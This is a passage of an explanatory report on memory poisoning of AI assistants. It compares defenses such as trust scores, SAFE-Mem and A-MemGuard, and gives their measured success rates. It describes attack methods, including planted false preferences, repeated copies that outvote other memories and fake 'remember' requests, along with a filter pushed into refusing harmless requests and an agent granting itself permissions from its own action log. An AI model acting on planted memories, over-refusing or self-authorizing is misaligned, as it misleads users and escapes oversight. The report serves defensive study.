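Here $\alpha$ is the evidence of good behavior and $\beta$ the evidence of bad behavior, such as contradicting established entries. A new agent starts with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, which gives a score of 0.67. By default, the software stops an agent from writing or deleting anything if its score falls below 0.3.

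In simulations of 200 operations per agent, honest agents ended with an average score of 0.945 and an agent that planted false entries from the start ended with 0.048. Another agent behaved well for 100 operations and then started writing contradictory entries. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

The software would therefore block this agent, but too late. If each false write counted equally, the agent would make about 77 of its 100 false writes before its score dropped below 0.3. The influence limiter acts earlier, because it limits each rating's effect before anyone knows whether the rating is honest. This matters a great deal for an assistant, because an attacker may need only one false entry.

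In many of the attacks in this report, the score also rates the wrong party. If Alice's assistant saves a claim from Eve's website, the score rates the assistant as the writer of that memory, and the assistant has probably earned a high score by saving genuine notes. Scoring websites and email senders would make more sense, but most of them supply too few memories to build a record, and Eve can always open a new site.

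It's also unclear what should count as good behavior. The influence limiter checks a prediction against the rating Alice later gives. But if Alice enjoys Eve's novel, that doesn't show the stored preference was hers to begin with.

### Keeping a claim without giving it authority

An assistant can remember what a web page said without treating it as the user's wish. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a safety filter that learns from stored examples of harmful and harmless requests. The filter's model receives these examples as "non-authoritative context", so they inform its decision but don't determine it.

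To test this, the researchers gave an attacker direct access to the filter's memory. Even when they added false examples at a rate of 20%, the filter let through at most 2.1% of harmful requests, the same as with a clean memory. But false examples designed to make it refuse harmless requests raised refusals from 10.8% to 32.1%, so describing the examples as non-authoritative didn't prevent every kind of damage. Ranking unverified examples much lower kept the false ones from being retrieved and brought refusals back to 10.8%.

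Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, apply the idea to assistants. They sort stored claims into five kinds, according to how much each can affect what an assistant does: descriptions of what a source said, facts about someone, preferences, rules and permissions. The source limits how the assistant may use a claim. A sentence from a web page or email counts only as a description, whatever it says, while Alice's own messages can establish any of the five kinds for her. The level at which a claim can be used is the lower of the two:

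$$\text{level}=\min(\text{kind},\ \text{authority of the source})$$

When Alice asks a question, a language model determines what kind of claim the answer requires. Suppose Eve's page contains the claim that Alice prefers Eve's novels. If Alice asks what was on the page, the answer requires only a description, so the software can retrieve the claim. If she asks what to read next, the answer requires a preference, so the software leaves the claim out. Outside information therefore remains available for the purposes it suits, which was difficult with Karunanidhi's preference for trusted sources.

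On the MPBench attacks, this method reduced the success rate from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. As in the tests of the safety filter, withholding a claim worked better than labeling it. When the unsuitable claims stayed in the model's context but were marked as descriptions, the success rates were 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini.

Repetition and disguises helped the attacker very little, because the software relies on how a sentence reached it rather than on its wording. Signing attack texts with the user's name, or adding a fake request to remember them, raised the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. Five reworded copies of an attack succeeded no more than 7.5% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. Against A-MemGuard, which checks for agreement among memories, five copies succeeded 68.1% of the time because they became the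 majority.

But the promotional buttons that Microsoft found would probably defeat this defense. They put the company's text into the user's own message, where it would have the user's full authority, and Li and colleagues assume that attackers can't do this. Text that a user pastes into a chat raises the same problem. *FORGETMENOT* tested pasted text containing personal details and words such as "remember". Copilot stored 65% of the details, up from 40% in ordinary conversations, and Claude stored 47%, up from 31%. The test used private details instead of false preferences, but it shows that an assistant can mistake pasted words for a request from the user.

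SAFE-Mem also lets people establish only their own preferences in a shared memory, so Bob's statements can't set Alice's. The researchers tested this rule against MINJA, the attack in which one user's requests mislead an agent that serves others. The agent still drafted code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but a final check stopped all of it from running. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped the attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that honest requests would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

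### What the protection costs

An assistant could avoid most of these attacks by never using outside text. Li and colleagues compared their system with TMA-NM, a defense they set up to withhold everything derived from outside content. The table shows results with GPT-5.6-terra. The third column covers things that users had explicitly asked the assistant to remember. The last column shows how often the assistant avoided repeating something as a fact about the user when a document had only suggested it.

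| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Requested memories recalled | Suggestions not treated as facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 35.1% |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1% | 70.3% | 42.1% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 9.6% | 94.7% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

TMA-NM stopped about as many attacks as SAFE-Mem but lost most of what users wanted to keep, because users' requests usually came alongside outside content. SAFE-Mem recalled more than the undefended assistant, partly because it also retrieves the user's original words. On a separate test of long conversations, SAFE-Mem answered 61.3% of questions correctly, and the undefended assistant answered 50.2%. Without its authority check, SAFE-Mem scored 64.9%, so the check lowered its score by 3.6 points.

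The last column is less encouraging, because SAFE-Mem still presented a suggestion as a fact about the user in just over half of these cases. Nobody was attacking the assistant here, but an attacker could try to exploit the same mistake.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) examined the trade-off by tightening the rules for saving memories in three steps. Their attacks arrived in emails and calendar invitations. Without a defense, 98% got into memory, and the assistants acted on about 60%.

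The mildest rule asks a language model whether an entry would be useful, and it let most attacks through. The second gives each entry four scores between 0 and 1, for usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, type $t$ and how clearly the software can identify the origin, $o$. It saves the entry if

$$0.6u+0.4r>0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o)<0.6$$

The second condition is meant to keep out dangerous entries. It multiplies an entry's type score, which is 1 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0 for a fact, by one minus the entry's reliability. Even a preference from a completely unknown source scores only $0.5\times(1-0)=0.5$ and passes, so the rule can never reject a preference as dangerous. Such a preference also passes the first condition if the model considers it essential, even though its reliability is zero. The rule let in at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5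 Flash.

The strictest rule uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that an attack has manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, an average of 15% of attacks were still saved. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, couldn't apply the checklist reliably and saved 77% of attacks. Adding a check at retrieval reduced the share of attacks that changed the assistant's behavior to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

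The assistants lost little usefulness. In the memory system that Torres and colleagues discuss in detail, the score for how closely answers matched the expected ones fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the three stronger models. But the questions were about contacts, deadlines and meetings in an invented working week. The checklist gives an entry the lowest safety score if it could change the assistant's behavior, which most useful preferences are meant to do. A test with more personal tastes might therefore show a larger loss. The attackers also didn't know about the defense, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

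### Can the user check each memory?

Alice knows whether a stored sentence is true of her, which no filter can tell from the sentence alone. An assistant could ask her to confirm each preference before saving it. This would stop many false entries if she read the questions carefully, but she would get a lot of questions.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4.64% came from a direct command by the user. Dash, Wu and colleagues found about 4% in their donated data. If people had to approve the automatic entries, they would face about 20 requests for every memory they now create on purpose, and many would probably start approving them without reading them.

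An attacker can also exploit the user's approval. In MPBench, attacks that waited for the user to agree to something got into memory more often than those that took effect at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system accepts a false preference if someone persuades the user to endorse it, for example when the assistant offers to remember a web page's recommendation and the user agrees. A confirmation request therefore needs to show where the preference came from and how the assistant would use it.

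The assistant could instead ask when it is about to use a memory. Alice can more easily answer "Should I take into account that you prefer Eve's novels?" when she has just asked for a book. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of an AI companion wanted the assistant to ask before using what it remembered. Another preferred a list where users could mark entries as wrong or outdated, and two others talked about inspecting, changing or deleting memories. These four opinions don't show what most users want, or how they would respond after being asked many times.

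Reviewing a list takes less effort, provided the list is complete and easy to find. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators stop developers from burying memory controls in the settings. Liu and colleagues want users to be able to tell what they said from what the system inferred. That would help Alice notice that she had never expressed an interest in Eve's novels.

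Current products fall short of this. Memory pages can be incomplete, and *FORGETMENOT* found that asking the assistant for a general summary didn't fill the gaps. ChatGPT revealed 31% of the details when asked what it remembered about the user, but 71% when asked about each one specifically. For Claude, the figures were 6% and 25%. But Alice can't ask about a specific false preference unless she already suspects it.

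No one appears to have published how often people open these pages or correct an entry. The experiments on memory poisoning mostly use simulated users, so they don't capture how real people get bored or forget to check. Even someone who reviewed their assistant's memory every month would leave a false entry in place for about two weeks on average.

### Undoing a false preference

Deleting a false memory may not remove its effects. Suppose Alice's assistant recommends Eve's novel because of a planted preference and saves a note that Alice liked the suggestion. A later summary combines this note with facts about her job and commute. If Alice then deletes the planted preference, the note and the summary will still count in Eve's favor.

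An assistant's records of its own actions can be misleading even without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly fed an agent's action log back into its memory. After three rounds, the memory contained 171 records of permissions based only on the agent's own log, compared with four when the researchers added neutral text instead. The experiment was about permissions, but a record of past recommendations could turn into a supposed preference in the same way.

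To undo this, the software needs a record of which entries came from which others. SAFE-Mem links each claim to its source and gives a claim that draws on several sources the authority of the weakest. The note about Eve's novel would therefore count only as a description, and the assistant wouldn't treat it as a preference, even if Alice hadn't noticed anything yet.

These links could also help the software find everything derived from a false entry, but deleting it all would remove the facts about Alice's job and commute too. Rebuilding the summary from its genuine sources would preserve those facts. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark with 310 cases, tests whether an agent can repair a poisoned memory without losing harmless entries.

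Rebuilding a summary requires the original conversations, which users may have deleted for privacy. Deleted information can also persist. *FORGETMENOT* found that after all stored memories and chats were deleted, when asked about specific details, ChatGPT still revealed them 27% of the time and Copilot 24%, compared with less than 1% for Claude and none for Gemini. So in some products, a user who finds a false preference and deletes everything can't be sure it is gone.
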